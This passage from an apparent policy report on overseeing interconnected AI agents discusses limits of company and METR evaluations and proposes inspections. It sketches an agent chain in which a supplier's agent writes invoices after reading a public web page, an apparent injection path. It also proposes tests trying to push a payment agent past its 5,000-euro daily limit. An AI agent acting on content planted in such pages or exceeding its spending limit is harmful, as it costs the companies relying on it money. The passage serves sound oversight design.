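All of the OpenAI assessments concern models in training or in use inside the company. None is meant to identify which outside agents a customer's agent can reach, and a developer often couldn't tell the evaluators that.

Inspecting several companies doesn't automatically solve the problem either. METR assessed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it looked at how each used AI internally, and each company approved what METR could disclose. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect the companies' secrets but make it harder for one team to notice that its findings fit together with another's.

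An inspector inside one of Archegos's prime brokers would have lacked the same information as the bank. Likewise, an inspector at the payment company in the parts purchase would see that the company's agent accepts invoices from the manufacturer's agent, but not that the supplier's agent writes those invoices after reading a public web page.

Inspectors are better placed to check whether a company's reports are true. At the payment company, they could compare the permission record with the software's actual settings and try to make the agent exceed its limit of 5,000 euros a day. They could check a random sample of companies this way before a secure computation. The companies could commit to the same records with a digital signature, so that none could pass the inspection with one record and enter another in the computation. The regulator could then look for paths between companies without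 holding a map that anyone could steal.
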